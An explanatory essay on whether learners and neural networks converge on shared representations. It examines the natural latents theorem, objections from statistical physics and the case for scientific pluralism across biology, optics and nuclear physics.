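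The bias also comes close to satisfying redundancy, because either half of the flips gives an estimate that is usually within about four percentage points of the true value. Redundancy holds only at limited precision, since 500 flips can't determine the bias to ten decimal places.

The exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips is not a natural latent. Anyone who knows it and has seen 999 of the flips can deduce the last one, so the flips are not independent given that number. Wentworth and Lorell warn in an earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Math*, that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents come from fine detail of this kind. A natural latent often has to be slightly blurred, which matters in the dispute about gases.

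The division into parts also matters. A system of just three flips, with each flip as a separate part, has no natural latent. Redundancy would require the latent to be recoverable from the first flip alone, so it could hold no more than the result of that flip, which the other two flips don't reveal.

### Translating between two learners

The theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who each model the same observations. It assumes that they assign the same probability to every combination of observations, that they divide the observations into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each learner's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

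The reason is easiest to see in the exact case. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, so that she can compute it from either part. Given Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so her two results must be independent as well. But the results are also always equal, and two variables can be both independent and equal only if they are constant. Alice's latent is therefore constant once Bob's is known, which means that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

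For the other direction, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since conditioning on either makes the two parts independent. If Alice's latent is a function of whichever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of each part separately, which is the redundancy condition. A reader of *Natural Latents* noted that the theorem must also assume mediation for Alice, because otherwise her latent could be a constant, which is trivially a function of anything.

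If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips and a cruder latent, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. The batches nearly always agree unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's majority. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Such error bounds took time to develop, and in a reply to *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his earlier results to finite approximations.

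Wentworth and Lorell also suggest a reason for learners to converge. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a learner with limited memory has an incentive to keep it and discard the rest. They present this as an intuition, and the theorem doesn't prove that any particular learner will do so. Bob could memorize all the flips, and his latent would then determine the bias but contain much more. The theorem also doesn't limit how hard the translation might be to compute.

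The theorem also does not imply that two networks with the same natural latent will score highly on the similarity measures. Suppose one network represents the state of a gas by its pressure and temperature, and another by its pressure and density. In suitable units, pressure is density times temperature, so either pair determines the other.

| State | Pressure | Temperature | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
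| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the network that stores temperature, A is 1 unit from C and about 1.4 from B. In the network that stores density, A is 1 unit from B and about 1.4 from C. A's nearest neighbour therefore differs between the two networks, even though they contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations, but overlap between neighbours does not guarantee equivalence of latents, or vice versa.

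### The ideal gas

The usual physical example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. At equilibrium, measuring either of two small, well-separated regions, each with an enormous number of molecules, gives almost the same temperature, as redundancy requires. Given the temperature, the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in one region indicate almost nothing about those in the other, as mediation requires.

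A similar argument works over time. If the gas is isolated, its energy stays the same while collisions scramble nearly everything else. The energy is therefore a natural latent between the state of the gas now and its state some time later.

The latent depends on the physical arrangement. As *Natural Latents: The Concepts* explains, two gases that push on each other through a piston reach the same pressure but can have different temperatures. If they exchange heat instead, they reach the same temperature. If a gas freezes into a rigid solid, the solid's shape becomes a natural latent across different times, because it can be measured at any of them. Defenders of the hypothesis can accept all these changes, because the arrangement determines which variables are natural in each case.

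Margot Stakenborg, who has a background in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, argued in 2026 that even the gas example does not support the hypothesis. She accepts the theorem but denies that natural latents are features of the world that any capable learner would find. She holds that macroscopic variables such as temperature depend on choices and assumptions that the microscopic physics doesn't supply, mainly a choice of coarse-graining, an assumption about initial conditions, and idealized limits. She also argues separately that shared human data explains the similarity of today's networks.

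### Does the choice of cells matter?

A microstate of a gas specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a group of microstates that count as the same for some purpose, such as all those with a given energy. Coarse-graining means replacing the exact microstate with a coarser description. Boltzmann's entropy measures how many microstates a macrostate contains:

$$S_B=k\log W,$$

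where $W$ is the number of microstates and $k$ is a constant. But positions and velocities vary continuously, so every macrostate contains infinitely many microstates. To get a finite number, physicists divide the range of possible states into small cells and count the cells. Stakenborg objects that the size of the cells is arbitrary, which makes the entropy arbitrary too.

Changing the size of the cells can change the value of the entropy without changing the entropy difference between two states. If a box holds four molecules and we record only whether each is in the left or right half, there are 6 ways to have two on each side and 1 way to have all four on the left. If we then divide each half into two cells, each molecule has twice as many possible locations, so every earlier arrangement becomes 16, and the counts become 96 and 16. Both entropies rise by $k\log 16$, so the difference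 between them stays the same, and the even split is still six times as common.

Stakenborg's objection is stronger when it concerns how to group microstates. We can group the states of a gas by energy, or by whether one particular molecule is on the left. Both are legitimate ways to coarse-grain, and nothing in the definition of entropy makes one better than the other.

The dynamics of the system can favour one of them, however. Imagine a particle that moves between two rooms, each with a left and a right half. Every minute it lands in either half of its room with equal probability, but it passes through the door to the other room only about once in a million minutes. There are three ways to sort the four possible locations into two pairs:

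| Grouping | Chance that the particle is in the same group an hour later |
|---|---|
| by room | about 99.99 percent |
| by half (left or right) | 50 percent |
| diagonally (left of one room with right of the other) | 50 percent |

Anyone may use any of these groupings, but only the room helps to predict where the particle will be. The room is also a natural latent between the two times. We can infer it from either location, and once we know it, the earlier location provides no further information about the later one.

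Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as timescale separation, in which one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over a certain period while the rest gets scrambled. In an isolated gas, the conserved energy corresponds to the room, and the details of the molecular motion correspond to the halves. This is a good reply to the claim that an observer could just as well have chosen other variables, but it doesn't settle which timescale to use. Over ten million minutes, even information about the starting room is lost, and over a few seconds the starting half matters too.

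### Where the observer's precision enters

The other standard definition of entropy, due to Gibbs, reveals a deeper problem. It uses a probability distribution $\rho$ over exact microstates:

$$S_G=-k\int\rho\log\rho .$$

The classical laws of motion map each microstate to exactly one later microstate, and different microstates never merge, so the Gibbs entropy of an isolated gas never changes. Entropy rises only if one averages the distribution within each cell of phase space. Stakenborg concludes that the growth of entropy depends on the level of description.

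The same fact affects natural latents. If one could describe the gas with perfect precision, its state now would determine its state an hour later, and vice versa. The natural latent between the two states would then be the entire microstate, and the energy would no longer satisfy mediation. So a sufficiently extreme change in precision changes which variable is natural, and on this point Stakenborg is right that the latent isn't a property of the molecules alone.

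A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* made a related point about separate regions of a gas. If one side of a room was once warmer than the other, faint correlations between the molecules remain after the temperature has evened out. A computer with unlimited power could use these correlations to infer more about one region from another than it could from pressure and temperature alone.

No real observer comes close to this precision, because collisions magnify small errors. Even if each collision only doubled an error, predicting 100 collisions ahead would require initial measurements about $10^{30}$ times more precise than the prediction. An observer with measurements a thousand times better than ours could predict only about ten collisions further ahead. Energy is therefore the right summary for observers with a very wide range of instruments and interests, provided that they want to predict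 the gas well beyond those first moments. A convergence hypothesis about learners with finite resources needs only this weaker claim, not complete independence from observers.

### Initial conditions and idealized limits

The laws of motion work in both directions of time, so they don't by themselves explain why entropy rises toward the future and not toward the past. Stakenborg notes that the usual explanation adds an assumption that the universe began with extremely low entropy. Initial conditions matter even in a single container. Suppose a gas has spread from the left half of a box to fill all of it, and someone then exactly reverses the velocity of every molecule. The gas will return to the left half, but no one could predict this from its energy.

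The natural latent of a gas therefore depends on how the gas came to be in its present state. That history is a fact about the world that observers do not choose, so the abstraction is contingent but not relative to an observer.

The objection about idealized limits is weaker. Temperature is perfectly sharp only with infinitely many molecules, but natural latents can be approximate, so a finite number is enough. An estimate of temperature from the speeds of 100 molecules is typically off by about 8 percent, while for $10^{20}$ molecules the error is less than one part in ten billion. Someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable, but for ordinary amounts of gas almost any reasonable threshold gives the same result.

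Stakenborg also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature. The definition of a natural latent doesn't require a single basis, because the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ can differ. If a gas and radiation reach thermal equilibrium, one can compute their common temperature from either, using a different function for each.

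### Beyond the gas

Even a complete defence of the gas example would not show how much of the world resembles a gas. A letter in Inference notes that physicists have a well-established theory of why coarse-grained models agree in systems that are not driven from outside. The letter also discusses experiments on self-assembling clusters, some of them made of bacterial cells. According to the letter, the equations for the size of such clusters should generally differ from system to system, and they agreed in these experiments because of the choice of protocol.

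Everyday concepts fit the definition less neatly than temperature does. One dog isn't enough to work out the general properties of dogs, since it might have only three legs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* therefore takes large random groups of dogs as the parts, just as it groups the coin flips. This doesn't help when the parts are the atoms of a single dog because, as a reader objected, no individual atom distinguishes a dog from a cat or an elephant. The reply from the authors' side accepted that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. One alternative is to require that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms be enough to recognize the dog. The obvious way to formalize this fails, and the reply described the problem as a topic of active research.

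Wentworth and Lorell's best evidence that everyday concepts are natural in some sense comes from language. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of one megabyte, and vastly more ways to divide them into dogs and everything else. Yet people usually grasp what others mean by "dog" after one to five examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word. But people have similar senses and brains, so their agreement doesn't show how much of the narrowing is due to the world.

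*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that similarities between learners account for almost all of the convergence. In its example, two players who differ only in their goals play on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. The first scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the second for a white rim around a black centre. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably learn the categories "top" and "bottom", and the second "rim" and "centre".

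A defender replied in the discussion that the hypothesis applies to systems with fairly general abilities, and that narrower systems may use only some of the available abstractions. The defender agreed that if general systems failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed, this would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore testable, at least once someone specifies how general a system has to be. The pixel game isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because its pixels start out in random colours. No part of the grid carries information about any other, so there is no informative natural latent to find, and the categories the players learn come from their goals.

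## The pluralist case: scientific representations depend on practices and domains

In the pixel game, the players' categories come from their goals because the grid has no structure of its own. In science there is plenty of structure to find, but practice-based pluralists similarly argue that scientists with different aims and instruments pick out different parts of it.

The pluralist case combines an account of what a representation is with examples from biology and physics. It needs both because, even if every representation depends on someone's purpose, a single model could be enough if all scientists shared one purpose.

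### Representation as use

Suppose an ant crawls across sand and leaves a track that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and didn't intend to make a picture. The resemblance alone doesn't make the track a portrait, though someone who finds it could use it as one.

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argues that the same is true of scientific models. He opposes theories that reduce representation to similarity or to isomorphism (a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves the relations within them). He accepts that scientists often use similarity to represent things, but denies that similarity is what makes one thing represent another.

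The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) gives several reasons for this view. Representation has a direction: a photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph, even though the two are similar. Representations can also be wrong. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons inside a ball of positive charge, is inaccurate but still represents atoms, so a model doesn't have to match its target to represent it.

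The same structure can also occur in very different systems. For small swings, a pendulum obeys the equation

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-\omega^2x ,$$

where $x$ is its angle and $\omega$ sets how fast it swings. The charge in a simple electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor obeys the same equation, with $x$ as the charge. Nothing in the equation determines which of the two it represents, so a physicist has to decide.

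Ronald Giere therefore includes the user in his account, in which agents intend to use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose and specify the respects in which the two are supposed to be similar. This explains why the model represents the world and not the reverse, and it allows for error, since the supposed similarity may not exist. Bas van Fraassen similarly holds that nothing is a representation unless someone uses, makes or takes it to represent something as being a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that similarity then becomes a standard of accuracy, while the user's act determines what the model is about.

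A user's decision isn't enough for scientific representation either. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen suggest that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does, but nobody could learn anything about Madagascar by studying the salt shaker. Suárez's later account therefore requires a model to let its users draw inferences about its target. A map of an underground railway meets this condition even though it distorts distances. Passengers can use it to work out where to change trains, and whether their conclusions are correct depends on the railway itself.

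Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, describes the conflict between similarity-based and use-based accounts as only apparent. This seems right for most models, since users decide what a model is for and its relations to its target determine how well it works. Pluralists need both kinds of account, because otherwise one model would be as good as any other.

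### Three strengths of pluralism

Pluralists often compare scientific representations to maps, because what a cartographer includes depends on the map's intended use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) uses the comparison to explain how representations can depend on our interests and still be right or wrong about the world. The comparison can also help separate three claims of different strength.

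The weakest pluralist claim, which almost nobody denies, is that the same subject can have many useful representations. For example, a hiker wants a map with contour lines and a driver wants one with road numbers, though a single larger map could include both.

A stronger claim is that there is no single best representation. For flat maps of the whole world, this is a mathematical fact, because no flat map can preserve both angles and relative areas everywhere. Mercator's projection preserves angles, which helps sailors keep to a compass course. But at a latitude of 60 degrees it doubles all lengths relative to the equator, so it makes areas four times too large. An equal-area map preserves relative areas but distorts angles. Which map is better depends on the purpose.

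The strongest pluralist claim is that there is no single structure to represent. World maps don't support this, because they all represent one globe, and its shape explains why flat maps have to differ. To defend the claim, a pluralist would have to find a scientific subject with nothing that corresponds to the globe.

Many pluralists don't go this far. In 2006, Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters defined monism as the view that a science ultimately aims at a single complete account of its subject, derived from one set of fundamental principles (discussed in Ross 2025, *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*). As pluralists, they claimed only that there are no definitive arguments for monism and that having many approaches isn't necessarily a deficiency. This leaves open whether the world has a single structure.

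### Sorting the same birds twice

Species are the standard example. A species concept is a rule for deciding whether two organisms belong to the same species, and one list has more than twenty. *What species can teach us about theory* (Magnus, 2012) discusses three main kinds. Character-based concepts group organisms by features such as anatomy or chemistry, biological concepts by whether they interbreed, and phylogenetic concepts by common ancestry.

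Interbreeding and ancestry can group the same organisms differently. Imagine a population of birds that splits in two. One part settles on North Island, and the other later splits again between West Island and East Island. The East Island birds develop a new song and stop mating with the others. The North and West birds keep the old song and still mate when a storm occasionally brings them together.

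| Criterion | Belong together | Stands apart |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | North and West | East |
| Closest ancestry | West and East | North |

Two biologists studying these birds may need different groupings, and each would be misled by the grouping the other needs. If a gene for disease resistance appears on North Island, a biologist who wants to know where it could spread needs the grouping by interbreeding, which shows that the gene could reach West but not East. Another biologist finds an unusual enzyme in the East Island birds and wants to know where else to look for it. Ancestry is the better guide here, because the enzyme may come from a mutation in the ancestors that East and West share.

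Each concept also fails for some organisms. Magnus notes that a concept based on interbreeding can't classify organisms that reproduce asexually. It also gives odd results across time. For example, a frozen Neanderthal who thawed today would not belong to the same species as his parents. Ancestry works badly for bacteria, which exchange genes so often that different parts of one organism can have different family trees. Even where the tree is clear, biologists have to decide how large a branch counts as a species. A character-based concept can classify any organism, but someone has to choose the characters and decide how much difference is enough.

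John Dupré generalizes from such cases to a view he calls promiscuous realism. He holds that we can sort organisms into kinds in many ways that matter for various concerns, and that none of these ways is privileged. These classifications cut across one another. Cooks distinguish broccoli from Brussels sprouts, while botanists place both in the species *Brassica oleracea*. Dupré considers the cook's kinds just as real as the botanist's, although he doesn't call them species.

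Some biologists are more restrictive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moderate pluralists accept only species that consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. They could therefore never put North and West in one species without East.

The island example supports the claim that there is no single best classification, since the two biologists need different ones, but it doesn't show that there is no single structure. The birds have one history of descent and one pattern of mating, and anyone who knew both could work out either grouping. Dupré argues in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that the world itself is disunified, but cross-cutting classifications aren't enough to establish that.

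### Models that leave things out

Sandra Mitchell argues for plurality on the grounds that every model is partial. Her example in *The landscape of integrative pluralism* (2023) is how a protein folds into its working shape. Physicists model the energy of the different shapes and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe the water more realistically, accounting for how some parts of the protein attract it and others repel it, but leave out the other molecules in the cell. Biologists include those molecules, some of which help the protein fold.

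All these scientists accept that a protein consists of physical matter. Mitchell argues that this doesn't mean a description in physics can replace the others, because the physicist's model is also partial and may omit what the biologist wants to explain. A model that included everything wouldn't help either, because it would duplicate the protein and be just as hard to understand.

This is a good argument against the idea that one complete model would be best for every purpose. But Mitchell assumes that there is one objective world and that accounts of its different features must not contradict one another. She calls her view integrative pluralism because she expects scientists to combine partial models where a problem requires it, without ending up with one theory of everything. Partial models of ant behaviour, for example, may concern chromosomes, the structure of the colony or how ants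 learn. Ross reports that Kellert, Longino and Waters consider integrative pluralism too close to monism because it assumes that correct models can be combined.

Some successful models seem impossible to combine. The liquid drop model treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of fluid whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours, and helps explain how nuclei split. The shell model treats the particles as moving almost independently, and explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes Margaret Morrison's objection that the conflict between models of the nucleus is too deep to be a matter of selecting different features.

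Michela Massimi's perspectival realism is a response to such cases. She holds that scientific knowledge always comes from a particular historical period and scientific practice, but is still knowledge of a world that doesn't depend on us. She argues that scientists can use conflicting models to explore what is possible, without asserting that each one describes the nucleus as it is. They therefore don't have to believe a contradiction. But on this view, we learn less from each model about what nuclei are actually like.

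Massimi's position supports several representations of a single reality. In their introduction to *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), Massimi and McCoy write that perspectivists typically share the realist's idea of truth as correspondence with the way things are. The plurality in their case studies lies in the scientists' goals, which don't change the facts.

### Rays, waves and the rainbow

Physicists know exactly how two representations of light are related. Ray optics treats light as travelling along lines that bend when they enter water. A ray that enters a raindrop and reflects once off the back leaves at an angle to the line back to the sun. As the point of entry moves from the middle of the drop to the edge, this angle rises to about 42 degrees and then falls. Many rays therefore leave close to 42 degrees, where we see the rainbow.

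An edge where rays bunch together in this way is a caustic. Ray optics gives an infinite brightness at the caustic and complete darkness just outside it. Real rainbows have neither, and they sometimes have faint extra bands on the inside. George Airy explained these bands in 1838 by treating light as a wave. Let $x$ be the distance from the caustic, positive on the bright side, and let $\lambda$ be the wavelength relative to the size of the drop. In suitable units, the brightness is

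$$I_{\text{ray}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{x}}\quad (x>0),\qquad I_{\text{wave}}=\frac{2\pi}{\lambda^{1/3}}\,\mathrm{Ai}^2\!\left(-\frac{x}{\lambda^{2/3}}\right).$$

The Airy function $\mathrm{Ai}$ oscillates on the bright side, which produces the bands, and fades smoothly on the dark side.

As the wavelength approaches zero, the brightness given by the wave formula approaches the ray value only when averaged over many bands. If the wavelength shrinks to an eighth of its size, the bands become four times narrower and the brightest one becomes twice as bright. At the caustic, the brightness grows without limit. At any fixed point on the bright side, it keeps oscillating between zero and twice the ray value, however small the wavelength becomes.

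Physicists call a limit of this kind singular. Other theories, such as Einstein's and Newton's theories of motion, are related more smoothly. An object's momentum is 0.5 percent higher in Einstein's theory than in Newton's at a tenth of the speed of light, and only 0.005 percent higher at a hundredth.

Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that wave optics doesn't make ray optics redundant, because the limit is singular. He asks why raindrops of different sizes and shapes all produce the same kind of pattern. An exact solution of the wave equation for one drop gives the brightness for that drop, but it doesn't show which details of the drop are irrelevant. Caustics do show this, because the rays still bunch together in the same way when the drop is slightly deformed, and waves near any caustic of this kind form Airy's pattern. The explanation therefore needs both waves,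 which account for the bands, and rays, which account for what all the drops have in common but aren't among the basic concepts of wave optics.

Gordon Belot objected in 2005 that a mathematician who knew only the wave equation could derive the equations for rays and caustics from it. These equations would then belong to the mathematics of the wave theory, and no one would need a second theory of light. Batterman replied that the equations explain the rainbow only if we interpret them in terms of rays, and that this interpretation comes from the older ray theory.

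Belot's objection is convincing if the question is what light consists of. Both sides agree that wave optics is more accurate wherever it disagrees with ray optics, so the rainbow doesn't show that light has no single structure. Batterman is more convincing about explanation, since even Belot's mathematician would have to use caustics to explain why the details of the drop don't matter. The rainbow is therefore evidence that we need more than one representation, even though one is clearly more accurate. Neither way of sorting the island birds is more accurate than the other.

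Realists can accept this much. Massimi and McCoy summarize an account of the rainbow by Juha Saatsi, who argues that an explanation can contain false assumptions and still correctly describe how one thing depends on another. For example, ray optics falsely assumes that light consists of rays, but it correctly implies that the bow would be smaller if the drops were made of a liquid that bends light more strongly.

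### Truth within a practice and laws within a domain

Hasok Chang bases his pluralism on what scientists do. He defines a system of practice as a coherent set of activities, such as measuring, classifying and predicting, that scientists perform to achieve certain aims. It is coherent if the activities support one another. Ross's example of incoherence is an archaeological dig with tools so crude that they would break the objects the team hopes to find.

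Chang judges a system first by whether it achieves its aims, and assesses truth only within a successful system. Within atomic chemistry, for example, it is true that the atomic weight of chlorine is about 35.5, because chemists have procedures for testing this claim and it passes. He also recommends that scientists cultivate several systems in the same field, so that the systems can satisfy different aims and benefit from contact with one another. Chang applies this to the eighteenth-century dispute over phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed was released by burning materials. He argues that chemists abandoned the phlogiston system too early, since it could explain, among other things, why metals have so many properties in common.

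This supports the claim that no single system is best, at least as long as scientists have more than one legitimate aim, but it doesn't support the claim that there is no single structure. Chang himself says that science should maximize our contact with reality, and two systems could be in contact with the same reality.

Nancy Cartwright argues that the world itself may be orderly in some places and unruly in others. She holds that we have good evidence for the laws of physics only in the orderly conditions where scientists can apply them, such as a laboratory or the solar system. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she uses Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown by the wind across a square in Vienna. Newton's mechanics can predict where a dropped coin will land, but no one has a model in mechanics that can do the same for the banknote. Cartwright concludes that we have no reason to assume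 that Newton's laws govern the banknote's motion.

If Cartwright is right, there may be no single set of laws for a complete theory to describe. But physicists would fail to predict the banknote's path even if the laws held everywhere, because tiny differences in the wind would change the result. So the example doesn't show whether the laws are limited in scope or just too hard to apply. Cartwright can reply that success in the laboratory doesn't show this either. Her argument weakens the case for a single structure but doesn't rule one out.

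### The hope of unification

The most direct reply to pluralism is that plurality is temporary. In the 1920s, physicists had two versions of quantum theory that looked completely different, Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, and a pluralist in 1926 might have defended keeping both permanently. In 1932 John von Neumann showed that both expressed the same mathematical theory.

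However, Magnus cites F. A. Muller, who found that the 1926 versions were not equivalent and that physicists substantially developed both before von Neumann's proof. Working on both approaches was part of how physicists unified them. Philip Kitcher's earlier work allows for this. He accepted that scientists with different interests produce different representations, but required that they be able to translate the true statements of one representation into those of another.

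Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that some sciences can't be unified in this way. Economists make generalizations about money, which can consist of coins, paper or entries in a computer. These have no physical description in common, so a law about money doesn't correspond to any simple law of physics. A physicist with unlimited computing power might predict every payment without noticing that they were all payments. This is a strong reason to keep economics, but every payment could still be a physical event.

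The physicist Steven Weinberg hoped that explanations would converge on simpler and simpler principles until they reached a final theory. Mitchell replies that we should expect local unifications and partial reductions, and that scientists should pursue them where they work, but she objects to treating unification as the only path to understanding. Her view is compatible with Weinberg's hope, since a final theory could give the laws that everything obeys without being the best way to explain how a protein folds.

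### Structural realism

Another reply comes from structural realists, who accept that scientists describe the same things differently but hold that successful descriptions share a structure. Their position, which John Worrall revived in 1989, develops Poincaré's view that science retains knowledge of relations.

Structural realists can explain much of the optics example. Away from the caustic, the wave theory's average brightness equals the ray theory's brightness, so the newer theory preserves that relation even though it contains no rays. In the island example, they can treat descent and mating as two equally real sets of relations. The nucleus is harder for them, because the liquid drop and shell models disagree about the structure itself.

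Structural realism also has a general problem, which the mathematician Max Newman described in 1928. Suppose someone claims only that some relation puts three objects in order. This is true of any three objects, since one can always list them, so we learn only that there are at least three objects. To say something informative, structural realists have to specify which relations they mean, such as "is heavier than".

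They usually answer that only some relations count, for example those that appear in laws of nature. A pluralist can then ask whether one set of relations is right for every purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single target can have different structures under different descriptions. For example, we can describe a tetrahedron as four corners with an edge between every two of them, or as six edges, most pairs of which meet at a corner. But we can derive each description from the other, so this kind of plurality is harmless to a realist. Plurality threatens structural realism only where two descriptions can't be translated into each other and neither is more accurate.

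### Relativism and Ross's criticism

Critics worry that if truth and success depend on a practice, every practice will count as successful by its own standards. Pluralists reject this relativism, so they have to explain when two approaches merely differ and when they conflict. Ross argues that they have not managed to do so.

Longino requires every scientific community to provide places for criticism, respond to it, make its standards public and give different groups equal authority. Ross objects that each community has to interpret these rules, and will use its own values to decide, for instance, whether it has responded to criticism well enough. He makes a similar objection to Chang, who allows people to choose between systems according to what they value. Chang thinks a person with a sprained ankle could coherently go to either a hospital or an acupuncturist. Ross replies that Chang provides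 no objective way to assess the values behind the choice.

The pluralists' disagreement about the Milky Way gives some support to this criticism. Giere held that different scientific images of the galaxy are complementary, much as different kinds of colour vision are. Stéphanie Ruphy found that two leading models fit the data very well but give incompatible accounts of the galaxy's main parts. She avoids the conflict by treating the models as simulations of a hypothetical galaxy that resembles ours in some respects. If pluralists can't agree on whether two models conflict, they don't yet have a clear test for when models do.

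Ross also argues that pluralists misdescribe how science works. His main example is the evolutionary synthesis of about 1920 to 1950, when biologists connected genetics with Darwin's theory. R. A. Fisher thought that adaptation came mainly from natural selection in large populations, while Sewall Wright gave a larger role to chance in small, partly separate groups. They had a long dispute over this difference rather than just tolerating it, and both improved their arguments as a result. Ross concludes that scientists treat differences as conflicts until they have a positive reason to think otherwise. He recommends what he calls methodological monism, in which scientists aim at a single truth without any guarantee of reaching it.

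The example is less damaging to pluralism than Ross suggests. Fisher and Wright gave different answers to the same question about the same kind of populations, which most pluralists could also count as a conflict. Ross also acknowledges that the synthesis didn't unify biology under a single theory. But he is right that pluralists can't infer that two approaches should both stay just because both exist. Someone has to check whether they are compatible, and scientists who expect a single answer may be more likely to check.

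### Why dependence on practice need not be arbitrary

Pluralists answer the charge of relativism by separating the choice of a question from its answer. A biologist can choose to ask whether a gene can spread from North Island to East Island or which birds are most closely related, but the answer to either depends on facts about the birds. If she expects the gene to spread to East because the East and West birds are close relatives, she will be wrong regardless of what her community values.

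Some classifications are also useless for almost any scientific purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "gold or tiger". Scientists can learn a lot about gold and a lot about tigers, but little about the two as a single category. The properties of gold occur together for causal reasons, so a chemist who studies one sample can make predictions about others.

Magnus uses a similar argument to defend Dupré's promiscuous realism against critics who feared it would put creationist classifications on the same level as evolutionary ones. Magnus answers that biologists want to explain the complexity and history of organisms, and that creationist categories do this worse than any of the three kinds of species concept. A pluralist can therefore reject creationist categories without claiming that one species concept is best.

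This answer works as long as people agree on the purpose. Ross's objection still applies when they need a single classification, because the answer doesn't settle which purpose should take priority. Conservation agencies, for example, often need one official list of species. If the West Island birds died out, a list based on interbreeding would record the loss of one population of a surviving species, while a list that treated each island's branch of the family tree as a species would record an extinction.

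## What pluralists say about neural networks

Five critiques of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis from 2026 examine how the similarity between networks relates to developers' choices of training data and task, and to how people use the results. Choosing the data and task is similar to deciding what an official list of species is for, which someone has to do before an agency can draw up the list.

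None of the five critics denies that separately trained networks have similar representations. Some dispute the cause that Huh and colleagues propose, while others dispute only their conclusion about reality. Evidence about the cause would therefore matter only to the first group.

### Data from one region of the world

Stakenborg, who also disputed the natural latents of a gas, expects networks to learn matching representations and thinks their training data explain why. A vision model learns about cars from photographs that people took, and a language model learns about them from sentences that people wrote. Both therefore pick up regularities in how people photograph and describe cars.

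Human choices shape these data in two ways. Engineers designed cameras for the light that human eyes detect and microphones for the range of human hearing, and people decided what to record and keep. Stakenborg regards Wikipedia, large photo collections and archives of web pages as samples of a single source, the human internet. If she is right, networks trained on them are not independent, so their agreement counts for less as evidence.

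On her account, training leads networks to one region of the space of possible representations. The region depends on the physical scale of the things in the data, the human origin of the data, and the biases that today's networks share, such as the bias toward simple fits. She thinks other regions probably exist. A network trained only on cosmological data, for example, might organize its inputs by the distribution of dark matter and have nothing that corresponds to a chair.

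Stakenborg argues that human theories also shape the missing data that developers might add to try to remove the differences, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, because people build the instruments that produce these data with a theory in mind. For example, physicists ran the Large Hadron Collider at energies where their theory led them to look for the Higgs boson.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because instruments often record things that nobody expected. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson tried to get rid of a persistent noise in a radio antenna, and the noise turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. People built the antenna for their own purposes, but those purposes didn't produce the signal.

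Stakenborg also argues that physical theories for different scales often don't connect smoothly, as with the ray and wave theories of light, so more data might produce a patchwork of representations instead of a unified one. But two networks trained on both kinds of optical problem could learn the same two descriptions and the same rule for when to apply each, and their kernels would then match. Her argument therefore counts more against a single unified representation than against convergence.

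Stakenborg accepts that strong convergence may hold across many of the domains that matter to people. She disputes its cause, and therefore the inference that it reflects a structure that doesn't depend on observers. Her claim about other domains is so far a prediction, which researchers can test only with networks trained on very different subjects.

### Differences that follow a pattern

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, are more interested in how systems differ. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. They hypothesize that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it develops, and that two systems have similar representations to the extent that their constraints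 overlap. These constraints include an animal's surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, or a network's design, training data and objective.

Bosch and colleagues contrast this with the view that all capable systems approach one best representation. They argue that differences between systems should be noise or error on that view, but systematic and often useful if systems adapt to different constraints. Less detail can be an advantage, for instance. The human eye sees sharply only in a small central area, and a brain that processed the whole visual field in that much detail would have to be about ten times larger. An animal that has to dodge a predator benefits more from detecting a fast-approaching blur than from seeing fine detail.

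Pluralists point to many differences between species. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while human colour vision uses three. Bogong moths have visual neurons tuned to the stars, which they use as a compass, and migrating birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. Patterns of brain connectivity also reflect how closely species are related. Species that evolved in overlapping environments still differ, so environment alone can't account for the differences.

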